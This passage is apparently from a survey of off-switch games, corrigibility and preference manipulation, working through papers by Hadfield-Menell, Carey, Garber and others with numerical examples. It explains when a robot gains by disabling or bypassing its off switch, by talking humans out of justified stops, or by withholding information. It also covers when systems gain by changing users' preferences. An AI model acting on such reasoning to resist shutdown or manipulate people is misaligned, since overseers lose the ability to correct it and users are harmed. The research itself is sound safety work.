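The simulation, with 30,000 trials for each setting, followed this pattern. An assistant with no private knowledge did worse with each additional product it hid. The more the assistant knew, the more hiding helped, up to a point. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, even when it had quality information on only two of the five products and so knew less than the human.

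An assistant that underestimates someone's competence will therefore hide too much, and it will get little evidence of its mistake, because a person with one visible option can't demonstrate good judgement by choosing it. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems should disclose when they interfere and let users override it. For the list of CUDA versions, the assistant could show how many it has removed, with a button to restore them. If a user restored the list and installed a version that the assistant had wrongly removed, the assistant would get evidence that it had underestimated the user.

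## When does the agent gain by making shutdown less likely?

When someone presses a robot's off switch, the robot learns something about what they want and also stops. The reassuring result for direct learners covers only the effect of learning, not the effect of being stopped.

This is why the robot that was 95 percent sure of its +10/−10 plan did better by acting at once, for an average of 9, than by deferring, for 8.55, to a person who stops every bad plan but also one good plan in ten. After a press, the robot would still think the plan was good with probability 0.66 and worth about 3 on average, so it would carry on if it could treat the press as advice. Because the press actually stops the plan, the robot gains 0.45 on average by preventing the press, even though it interprets the press correctly.

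### How much human error the incentive survives

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second theorem gives the incentive to defer when the human makes mistakes. The robot's belief about the plan's value, U, is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the human lets through a plan worth U is π(U). Then

Δ = σ² × E[dπ/dU] − |μ| × Pr(C)

C is a correction, in which the human overrides what the robot would have done alone. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so the human corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so the human corrects it by letting it go ahead.

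The term |μ| × Pr(C) is the average loss from corrections if they were unrelated to the plan's merit. The term σ² × E[dπ/dU] is what the robot gains because corrections do depend on merit. The slope dπ/dU measures how much more likely approval becomes as the plan gets slightly better. The variance σ² multiplies the slope because a person who can tell good plans from bad is more useful to a robot that is less certain of the plan's merit.

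The formula follows from a property of bell curves. For any smooth function f, the average of U × f(U) equals μ times the average of f, plus σ² times the average slope of f. Setting f = π shows that deferring is worth μE[π] + σ²E[dπ/dU]. If μ is positive, acting at once is worth μ, and subtracting this from the value of deferring gives the formula.

In the table below, μ is 2. The noisy human approves a plan worth +10 with probability 0.84 and a plan worth −10 with probability 0.16.

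| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Human | Gain from informed corrections | Loss if corrections were random | Incentive to defer (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rational | 3.9 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | Noisy | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | Noisy | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

In the bottom row, the robot is fairly sure of its plan and the human is a poor judge of it, so the robot does better by acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

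The theorem also implies that the robot never gains by deferring if, on average, approval becomes less likely as plans get better. A person who presses the switch almost every time, whatever the plan, gives the robot little reason to wait, because π then barely changes with the quality of the plan.

Designers could strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making it less sure of everything, but this would also make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot produced the most value when it was as uncertain as a correct Bayesian update would have left it. Uncertainty beyond that level further raised the incentive to defer but reduced the value, which fell faster when the robot had more actions to choose from.

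The theorem requires a bell-shaped belief. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop this requirement and allow any pattern of human error. Their result needs only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Deferring is worth

P(good) × P(approve | good) × (average gain) − P(bad) × P(approve | bad) × (average loss)

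Suppose again that the robot's plan is worth +10 if good and −10 if bad, and that the robot thinks it has a 0.6 probability of being good. The human stops a good plan 20 percent of the time and never allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0 × 10 = 4.8. It would be worth 6 if the human made no mistakes, and acting at once is worth 2.

The robot does better to defer than to act as long as justified stops save more than wrongful stops waste. Here, justified stops save 4 and wrongful stops waste 1.2. Deferring loses its advantage as the robot becomes more confident, because there are more good plans to stop wrongly and fewer bad ones to catch. With this human, a robot that is more than 83 percent sure that its plan is good does better to bypass the switch.

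### Talking people out of it

The robot can also leave the switch working and persuade the human to be less likely to use it. Suppose this persuasion would prevent all the wrongful stops but also some of the justified ones.

| Share of justified stops that persuasion prevents | Value of persuading and then deferring |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 30% | 4.8 |
| 100% | 2 |

Deferring without persuasion is worth 4.8, so the agent gains from persuasion that prevents less than 30 percent of justified stops. The top row might represent a clear explanation of why good plans are good. In the bottom row, the human approves everything, which is as bad as bypassing the switch. The same incentive gives the agent a reason to offer the explanation and to use persuasion that gets bad plans approved, as long as that persuasion prevents less than 30 percent of justified stops.

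The direct learner's preference for informative signals doesn't prevent this. Before the persuasion, approval means the plan is certainly good, while a stop leaves a 0.23 probability that it is good. After persuasion that prevents a quarter of justified stops, approval raises that probability only to 0.86, but a stop means the plan is certainly bad. The answers after persuasion are slightly more useful for this decision. If the robot's figures are right, the human is also better off on average.

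The robot's figures may be wrong, however. If the human's true error rate is 2 percent, deferring without persuasion is worth 0.6 × 0.98 × 10 = 5.88, and persuasion lowers this to 5. A robot that believes the rate is 20 percent expects to gain 0.2 from persuasion but loses 0.88. At the true rate, persuasion would be worthwhile only if it prevented less than 3 percent of justified stops.

Experience may not correct the mistake. The robot expects to be stopped 52 percent of the time, but without persuasion this human would stop it only 41 percent of the time. If the robot's model fixes the error rate at 20 percent, it can explain the difference only by concluding that about 73 percent of its plans are good. It would then be willing to use persuasion that prevented up to 55 percent of justified stops. This is the likelihood problem again, because the robot sees how often people stop it but not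 how often they are right.

Confidence has a similar effect. The robot that was 95 percent sure of its plan gains from persuasion even if this prevents every justified stop, because its expected score rises from 8.55 to at least 9.

### Disabling the switch before learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn from that source and then decide whether to act. Suppose 60 percent of plans are good and worth 10, the rest are bad and worth −10, and the person's old messages correctly identify both kinds 95 percent of the time. Disabling the switch and following the messages is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5 on average. Deferring to the person, who stops every bad plan but also one good plan in five, is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8.

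The robot can do slightly better by still asking the person about the plans that the messages count against. The person will approve most of the good ones, which brings the total to 5.74. But the robot carries out the plans that the messages favour without asking, so the person can't stop them.

If the person were perfectly rational, deferring would be worth 6 and the robot would have no reason to tamper with the switch. If the messages were also perfect, following them would be worth 6 too, so the robot would no longer have a reason to keep the switch working. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to seek information, but it can get that information from sources other than the person at the switch.

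### Does an uncertain robot always want an answer?

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why a robot that is unsure of people's preferences might still not defer.

An agent might gain by making shutdown less likely if it doesn't value learning. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that use ranges of probabilities because nobody can supply exact ones, sometimes turn down free information. Designers might want such agents, since many people are cautious in the same ways. Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can't be certain that it will update correctly, because exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical machine can malfunction.

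This reason is weak in the original off-switch game. Deferring to a rational human there turns out at least as well as acting or switching off, whatever the facts are, so even a very cautious robot can accept deferring. The robot also doesn't need to update its beliefs, because the human's decision takes effect directly. Neth's point matters more when the human can err, or when the robot hears the human's answer and then decides for itself.

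Neth's other reason is that the robot may misread the answer. In an example adapted from Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5. Neth then imagines a noisy channel that sometimes turns her "yes" into "no" or her "no" into "yes". If Rob mishears one answer in fifty, deferring is worth only 39.7, so Rob does better to book without asking.

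Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the robot learns. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message before the other player acts. Here the human sends a list of comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. The robot estimates the human's tastes from the list and then tries a new recipe, does nothing or defers to the human.

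Benavoli and colleagues prove that the off-switch game's results about deference still hold in this setting. They add that if communication reduces utility, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human, because it already knows the answer the human would give.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred. Among robots that also kept an approximate record of their uncertainty, the choice of approximation made little difference to their decisions. The researchers conclude that systems which don't represent uncertainty risk disabling their own off switch. This claim is stronger than the simulations support, because the researchers treat every failure to defer as disabling the switch, and a robot that acts without asking may leave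 it intact.

A follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), identifies one way a robot could underestimate people. Someone who must choose between two options they can't compare may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and so look error-prone. RLHF usually requires raters to choose. A robot that learned from such choices could overestimate how often people make mistakes, which would give it less reason to defer to them and more reason to persuade them.

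When several robots interact, human error can increase deference rather than reduce it. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two robots that can each ask for supervision and are unsure whether their interests conflict. For some combinations of beliefs, one robot asks for supervision more often as the human becomes less rational.

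### When each side knows something the other doesn't

So far the human has known what the plan is worth, even if they sometimes chose badly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) makes the human perfectly rational but gives the human and the agent each only part of the relevant information.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI has some code for the job, and only the AI knows whether it is legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0, and running the code is worth:

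| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the person must decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so they agree. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average over both versions.

The AI does best by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. The AI bypasses the person, even though they are rational and share its goal, because they would otherwise refuse the legacy code that suits version 1.0. The downside is that the AI sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which loses 1 point, and the person cannot stop it.

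If the AI could tell the person which type of code it had, it could always wait, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the AI has an optimal strategy of always deferring if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, and an optimal strategy of never deferring if the human knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. These results hold even if neither side knows everything about the situation. The first result covers the original off-switch game, where the human knows U and the robot has no private information.

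Garber and colleagues found a case in which an AI does not defer more as the human learns more. In their example, the operating system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

The AI asks less often when the person can see more of the version number. If the person can see only the first digit, the AI does best by always waiting for approval. The person agrees only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the person can see the whole number, always waiting would give an average payoff of 7/6, but the AI can get 4/3 by running type A at once and asking only about type B. The person will refuse type B only on version 1.0, so the code runs in every case except the one that loses 5.

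Waiting also conveys information here. A person who knows the AI's strategy can infer from a request that the code is type B. When either side's information changes, the most useful thing for a request to reveal may change too, so the AI may ask more or less often. Garber and colleagues also give cases in which the AI waits less after it loses information, and others in which letting it send one more kind of message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

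Extra information never lowers the expected score if the person and the AI both play optimally. But it can lower it if the person doesn't consider why the AI is asking. The AI may then gain by keeping the person less informed, as in the cases of observation interference.

Garber and colleagues argue that people may have reason to mind when an AI avoids shutdown, even when it does so to give them more of what they want, because the shared score may leave out some of what they care about. They also say they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

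### Errors that the robot can't doubt

Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell argued in 2017 that a robot should not always obey, because people make mistakes and a robot that infers what they want can serve them better than one that follows every order. As *The Veto Variable* puts their result, obedience and the value the robot achieves "trade off against each other". The robot that was 95 percent sure of its plan, for example, would lower its expected score by 0.45 if it obeyed every press. Milli and colleagues proved that departing from human orders doesn't lower the expected reward if the robot's beliefs about the human's values are correct.

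In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) answered that an off switch is most needed when those beliefs are wrong. In Carey's scenarios, a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates the value of the risky route as 2 + 52θ.

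| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 1 |
| Risky route, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky route, as the faulty robot calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot is unsure about θ and treats orders as evidence about it. But it calculates that the risky route is better for both values of θ, so no order can change its choice. There is a 5 percent chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which subtracts 2.5 from the expected score. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected score is negative whatever orders the human gives.

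An off switch partway along the risky route helps only if it works whether or not the robot agrees, since the faulty robot would otherwise ignore it for the same reason as before. With such a switch, the human can order the safe route and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This plan scores 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can go around the part of the route where the switch works, the faulty robot does so, and the expected score is negative again.

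Carey also tried giving the robot extra reward for accepting shutdown. If the extra reward is large, even a robot that works correctly shuts down, so no work gets done. If it exactly replaces the reward the robot would lose by shutting down, it works only when bypassing the switch carries a small penalty. If bypassing the switch brings a small benefit, for example because the robot can reuse the switch's parts, the robot bypasses it.

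Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard against faulty models. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the orders it receives. If the model predicts them well, the robot starts using its own judgement; otherwise it keeps obeying. Carey describes a faulty robot that would pass this test. It can't tell a better action from a worse one, so it records both as the same action and always performs the worse one when left to itself. During the trial the human keeps ordering the better action, and the robot predicts every order perfectly. Once the trial ends, it always performs the worse action, so if the better action was to shut down, it will never obey a shutdown order.

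Milli and colleagues are right that perfect obedience makes a robot give up good plans, but obedience loses only 0.45 in the example with the 95 percent belief, while disobedience loses 50 in Carey's example. The robot that disobeys can't tell that it is in Carey's situation. Carey therefore wants the switch to depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify, so that it still works if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong.

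### Definitions of human control

An AI that always obeys shutdown requests can still make sure that none arrive. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, take this into account in their definition of control. Their example is a chatbot that scores points for keeping a user talking. It might ignore the user's request to stop, for instance by opening a new chat window, or it might steer the conversation so that the user never makes the request. They call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

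- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the AI shuts down, along with any other agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the AI continue would be worse on average than stopping it. Unnecessary requests are allowed.
- Caution: shutting the AI down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0.

Carey and Everitt prove that an AI which meets all three conditions has an expected value of at least 0 for the human.

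Vigilance depends on the human's behaviour, but the AI is responsible for ensuring it. In the persuasion example, the human can see what each plan is worth, so a robot fails the condition if it talks them out of even one justified stop. It passes if it only explains why good plans are good. Requiring vigilance rules out a gain of 0.2 if the 20 percent error rate is right, but prevents a loss of 0.88 if the true rate is 2 percent.

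The caution condition covers an AI that makes itself indispensable. Suppose the AI arranges things so that stopping it would mean a loss of 20. A sensible human will now let a plan worth −10 go ahead, and is still vigilant in doing so, since −10 is better than −20. The AI fails the caution condition even though it hasn't lied to anyone or touched the switch.

According to Carey and Everitt, a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. The claim about withholding seems too strong, because they define vigilance by what the human can observe. Suppose the robot with the +10/−10 plan hides everything that would reveal whether the plan is good. The plan is worth 2 on average, so a human who knows nothing more has no reason to stop it and counts as vigilant when they let it go ahead. The robot meets all three conditions, yet the expected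 value is 2, when it would be 6 if the human knew whether the plan was good and could veto it if it was bad. The definition guarantees that the human doesn't lose on average, but not that they can tell a good plan from a bad one.

Carey and Everitt compare this kind of control with "shutdown alignment", which requires only that the AI shut down when it should, whether or not it listens to anyone. A chatbot could meet that requirement by manipulating its user and then doing the opposite of what they say, if it can work out their real wishes from their distorted requests. Carey and Everitt object that if the user's values changed and they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would still do the opposite and score −1, when shutting down would have scored 0.

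An agent in an assistance game can behave in much the same way. In another example, a person has one of three preferences and reports it accurately unless the AI manipulates them. Under one of the AI's two models, manipulation shifts every report to the next option on the list, and under the other, reports stay accurate. An honest AI that takes the report at face value scores 2/3 under both models. Manipulating the person and decoding the report with the right model scores slightly more, so the optimal AI manipulates the person and decodes the report with whichever model it finds more probable. If that model is wrong, the AI's expected score is −2/3, which is worse than shutting down.

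Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true values, so an AI that could check these conditions exactly would already know what the human wants and would hardly need instructions. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and see the definitions as targets for methods that need less knowledge, such as training AIs to explain the consequences of their plans.

The definition also allows manipulation unrelated to shutdown. An AI may influence people's moods, preferences or other instructions, as long as letting it continue is still better for them on balance. In Carey and Everitt's example, a vigilant human would not shut down an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

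## What if the agent can change the human's preferences themselves?

In nearly all the games so far, an agent could mislead people, avoid them or stop them from intervening, but it couldn't change what they wanted. Assistance games rule out such changes by fixing θ before play begins.

Much of the case against steering assumes that the agent can't change the human's preferences. Turning the human into someone who wants a plan makes the plan better by that person's standards, which flattery doesn't do. Suppose the off-switch robot again has a plan worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, so that deferring is worth 6. If the robot can first change the human's tastes so that they will certainly value the plan at +10, and it scores the result by the new tastes, it gets 10. It therefore gains if changing the tastes reduces its score by less than 4. Conservation of expected belief doesn't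 prevent this, and the learning process has become riggable.

If the robot scores the result by the human's old tastes instead, it loses 4 by changing them, because the human will no longer veto the plan when it is bad. So the robot's incentive to change the human's tastes depends on whether it scores the result by the old tastes or the new ones.

### A reward function that moves

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* sets out a formal model of this problem, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, and lets actions change that too:

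T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any action, including one taken when the person has a different θ. In this model θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards from people mix them together.

An objective gives an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy makes their cognitive states develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. This definition includes side effects as well as influence that raises the system's score. For example, a system rewarded only for acting unpredictably might change its users even though it gains nothing from the change. It can be hard to define what doing nothing means. For a social media feed, it could mean showing the newest posts first, showing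 random posts or having no feed at all.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. Otherwise, he is his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores the theories at −100 and doing nothing at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores the theories at +100 and doing nothing at −100.

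Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, whatever state he is in at the time. The first dose of theories scores −100, because Bob is still in his ordinary state when he receives it, and every later dose scores +100.

| Steps planned | Show theories every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

With three or more steps, the best plan is to change Bob's preferences. A recommender system that maximises total clicks has roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

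Over three steps, ordinary Bob would score the conversion at −300 and inaction at +30, while the conspiracy theorist would score the conversion at +300 and inaction at −300. No plan is best by both standards, which the paper calls normative ambiguity.

Most people will side with ordinary Bob, but the numbers don't explain why. The paper's appendix describes Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to work out. Tired Diana scores a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. Once energised, she scores them +100 and −100, and wants nudges even for times when she will be tired. The numbers and the transitions are the same as Bob's. If the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no formula that uses only the numbers can get both cases right. Nudging Diana may be wrong, though, since she may have good reason to want some peace. A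 fuller description might separate the two cases, but the researchers doubt that reward-learning methods would capture everything relevant.

A defender of adding up the scores could reply that −100 is not low enough if conversion is really so bad for Bob. To protect himself from a ten-step plan, ordinary Bob would have to score the first dose below −800. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, ordinary Bob could lower his again, and so on without end. The researchers compare this to strategic voting.

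Adding up scores can also go wrong when the person's different selves agree. Suppose someone's first self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the self that influence produces scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction at every step, but over three steps inaction totals 15, while influencing twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Like the child who asked the worse parent, the agent picks a plan that both selves would score below constant inaction, because the plan also determines which self does the scoring. Calling this a favour to the person because the second self is happier assumes that 25 points mean the same to both selves, and it overrides a preference they share.

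### Whose judgement should count?

The paper compares eight objectives that differ in whose scores they use. Another of its examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows faults in these objectives that Bob's example doesn't. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, and he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it. If it did, he would dislike living as a poet and score each step at −10.

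| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does to ordinary Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
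| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts | The person they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged | A version the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Three of these use the person's present judgement. Under the real-time objective, the system doesn't turn Derek into a poet, because his unhappiness as a poet counts against the plan, but it does convert Bob to conspiracy theories. A myopic system doesn't convert Bob, but if he already believes in conspiracy theories, it will keep supplying them. It also pushes Derek into poetry, because each next step looks good to him before he takes it. Forbidding all influence prevents both changes, but it would also forbid a tutor from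 getting a pupil interested in mathematics, and in most of the paper's examples it permits only inaction.

The final objective relies on hindsight, which often improves people's judgement, but an AI can influence the preferences people will have when they look back. Even when the AI plans only one step ahead, converting Bob scores 100 by his new preferences, while leaving him alone scores 10 by his old ones. With Derek, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, so that he judges the result with the preferences he had when he dreamed of being a poet. RLHF resembles this objective because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds.

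Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences removes one reason for influence, since later changes can't alter the score, but it creates others. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one. If he drifts back to his ordinary self, who doesn't want the theories, the system converts him again. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for fresh feedback doesn't help, because a locked-in Bob will ask to stay as he is.

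Ordinary behaviour can also cause lock-in. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, a player can put onions into pots or deliver finished dishes. Suppose that doing either task makes the player like it more, and that a player who starts out caring only about deliveries would like both tasks equally after handling one onion. A robot that uses the player's initial preferences has a reason to block the player from the onions, even when using one would raise the team's score. A robot that uses real-time preferences has a reason to block deliveries until the player takes up onions, because each dish needs three onions and a player who likes handling them has more to enjoy.

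Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can even lead an AI to change those preferences. Becoming a poet scores highly by Derek's initial ambition, so the AI turns him into a poet who wishes he weren't one. In a similar example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI makes him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three. He then drinks two, which is perfect by his original standard but scores −5 by his new one.

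An AI that serves the preferences people would have developed without it doesn't freeze those preferences. But Derek would have kept his ambition, so the AI still makes him a poet. People's natural development can also go badly, and this AI wouldn't try to improve it. A designer could instead privilege one version of a person's preferences, such as what the person would want if they knew more and thought faster. Someone would then have to know which version to choose, and a designer who chose ambitious Derek's preferences would still get an unhappy poet.

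ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, allows a plan only if no possible version of the person expects a worse score from it than from inaction. This condition is called unambiguous desirability, the "UD" in the name. Among the plans that meet it, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

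For Bob, Derek and Diana, only inaction passes ParetoUD. ParetoUD also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose an article would please ordinary Bob but would slightly annoy him if he were a conspiracy theorist. ParetoUD forbids the AI to show it, even if the AI would never turn him into one. Dropping the conspiracy theorist's veto would fix this, but the designer would then have to decide which selves don't count, which the veto was meant to avoid.

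### Could one fixed reward function cover the changes?

Someone who favours direct learners might object that Bob's real values include opinions about how he should change. A single fixed θ could assign −1,000 to conversion whatever Bob later thought of it, in which case the agent would gain nothing by changing his mind.

Each of the eight objectives can be rewritten as an ordinary decision process with one fixed reward function and the same optimal policies. The construction stores the whole history in the state and gives the objective's score as a reward at the end. But somebody has to choose the objective first, because the construction works equally well for an objective that leads the agent to convert Bob.

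It is also unclear how an agent could learn such a θ. All its evidence comes from Bob in whatever state he is in at the time, so its likelihood has to specify how strongly his praise after a conversion counts as evidence about θ. If the likelihood treats the praise as sincere and well informed, the conversion will look like a success. If it treats every change of mind as a result of influence, the agent will ignore Bob even when he changed his mind because he learned something. The designer must therefore decide which changes are acceptable and build that decision into the likelihood, the part of the agent that data can't correct.

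### Planning less far ahead, or further

A short planning horizon helps prevent some kinds of influence, such as those that take many steps or lose points before they gain any. Bob, for example, is safe from a real-time system that plans only one or two steps.

A longer horizon removes this protection. The paper proves a theorem for real-time scoring in a finite world where each action's effect is certain, the person has two possible reward functions, and the change from the first to the second is permanent. If the average score per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough, because the change loses a fixed amount while the gain continues at every step. If the change loses 1,000 points and then gains half a point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 2,000 steps. Bob can change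 back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the same arithmetic applies.

Clickbait shows how a short horizon can fail. Suppose an ordinary article earns a site 2 points and clickbait earns 3, but after clickbait the user trusts the site less and every later step earns 1. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over three steps, opening with clickbait earns 5 and showing only ordinary articles earns 6, so a system that plans further ahead doesn't open with clickbait. If the third step is known to be the last, the best plan is to use clickbait there, for a total of 7. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a system that plans further ahead might also find ways to addict people, which takes more than one recommendation.

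Sometimes only intermediate horizons are risky. In another example from the paper, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who didn't know these numbers couldn't rely on a general rule about shortening or lengthening the horizon.

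A designer may not know how far ahead a system effectively plans. Some recommenders choose the next video by predicting how long the whole session will last. That prediction includes the effects of later recommendations, even though the recommenders seem to plan only one step ahead. If the developers keep retraining the predictor on the system's own results, and it becomes accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy that long-term planning would have found.

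### What separates manipulation from teaching

A good teacher also changes what people want, often on purpose and for pay. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation by four features, and definitions differ over which of them they require:

- **Incentive:** changing the person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences increases the reward that the system receives in training.
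- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person would have been better off without the influence.

An incentive to manipulate people is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to do so. A language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet, even if they bring it no reward. Another system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never learn how. Intent helps to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it. One proposed test is to change the system's circumstances and see whether it adapts to keep its influence over the person.

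Since teachers can have both incentive and intent, the difference must lie mostly in covertness and harm. People generally know when someone is honestly trying to persuade them, so they can argue or walk away. Covert influence removes that chance. Covertness is hard to test for, because asking people whether a system changed them may prompt them to say yes. It also doesn't settle whether influence is bad. For example, changing the default on an organ-donor form raises registrations through inertia, and many people approve of the result.

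If any change from a person's starting point counted as harm, a news feed that kept them informed would be harmful. Carroll and colleagues therefore discuss estimating how people would have changed without the system, as a baseline for comparison. Even a perfect estimate would only show how Bob would turn out with and without the system, and wouldn't establish which outcome is better for him.

The appendix to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* reviews two tests that philosophers have proposed for nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment afterwards. Bob's conversion passes this test, since he ends up delighted with it. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have corrupted that later judgment, and suggests that people should approve both before and after. Bob's conversion fails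 this second test, but so does nudging Diana if we ask her while she is tired. However, Pettigrew means approval based on people's overall values, which also give weight to what they value at other times, so Diana might approve if she considered more than her wish to stay on the couch. An AI applying the test would have to distinguish her overall values from her mood, which current reward learning does badly.

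### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Preventing every change in people's values would also be wrong. In *The Value Change Problem*, a 2023 sequence of forum posts, Nora Ammann asks AI developers to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and blocking legitimate ones. Reward lock-in is an example of blocking legitimate changes.

One possible criterion is how far people determine the change themselves. It separates Bob, who never asked for conspiracy theories, from someone who signs up for a course to become a different person. It is harder to apply to someone who signs a contract to restrict their future self, knowing that the future self will object, because both selves can claim to be determining their own life.

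Researchers have since run into the same problem in data. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral judgements shift over time. It recommends that a system give more weight to later answers if people are working out what they think, and treat the variation as noise if they are answering inconsistently. Suppose someone says "no" ten times and then "yes" ten times. The first treatment gives "yes" and the second gives an even split. If the system itself talked them into "yes", there is a case for trusting only the first ten answers. The system can't tell which of these happened from the answers alone.

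Another approach is to compromise between a person's selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues against freezing people's current values, since this could prevent transformative experiences, and cites Pettigrew's proposal to weight a person's past, present and future values. The result depends heavily on the weights. At each step, converting Bob loses 110 points by ordinary Bob's scores and gains 200 by the conspiracy theorist's. An AI that gave both versions equal weight would therefore favor the more fanatical one and convert him. With fixed weights, it would leave him unconverted only if ordinary Bob had more than about 65 percent of the total.

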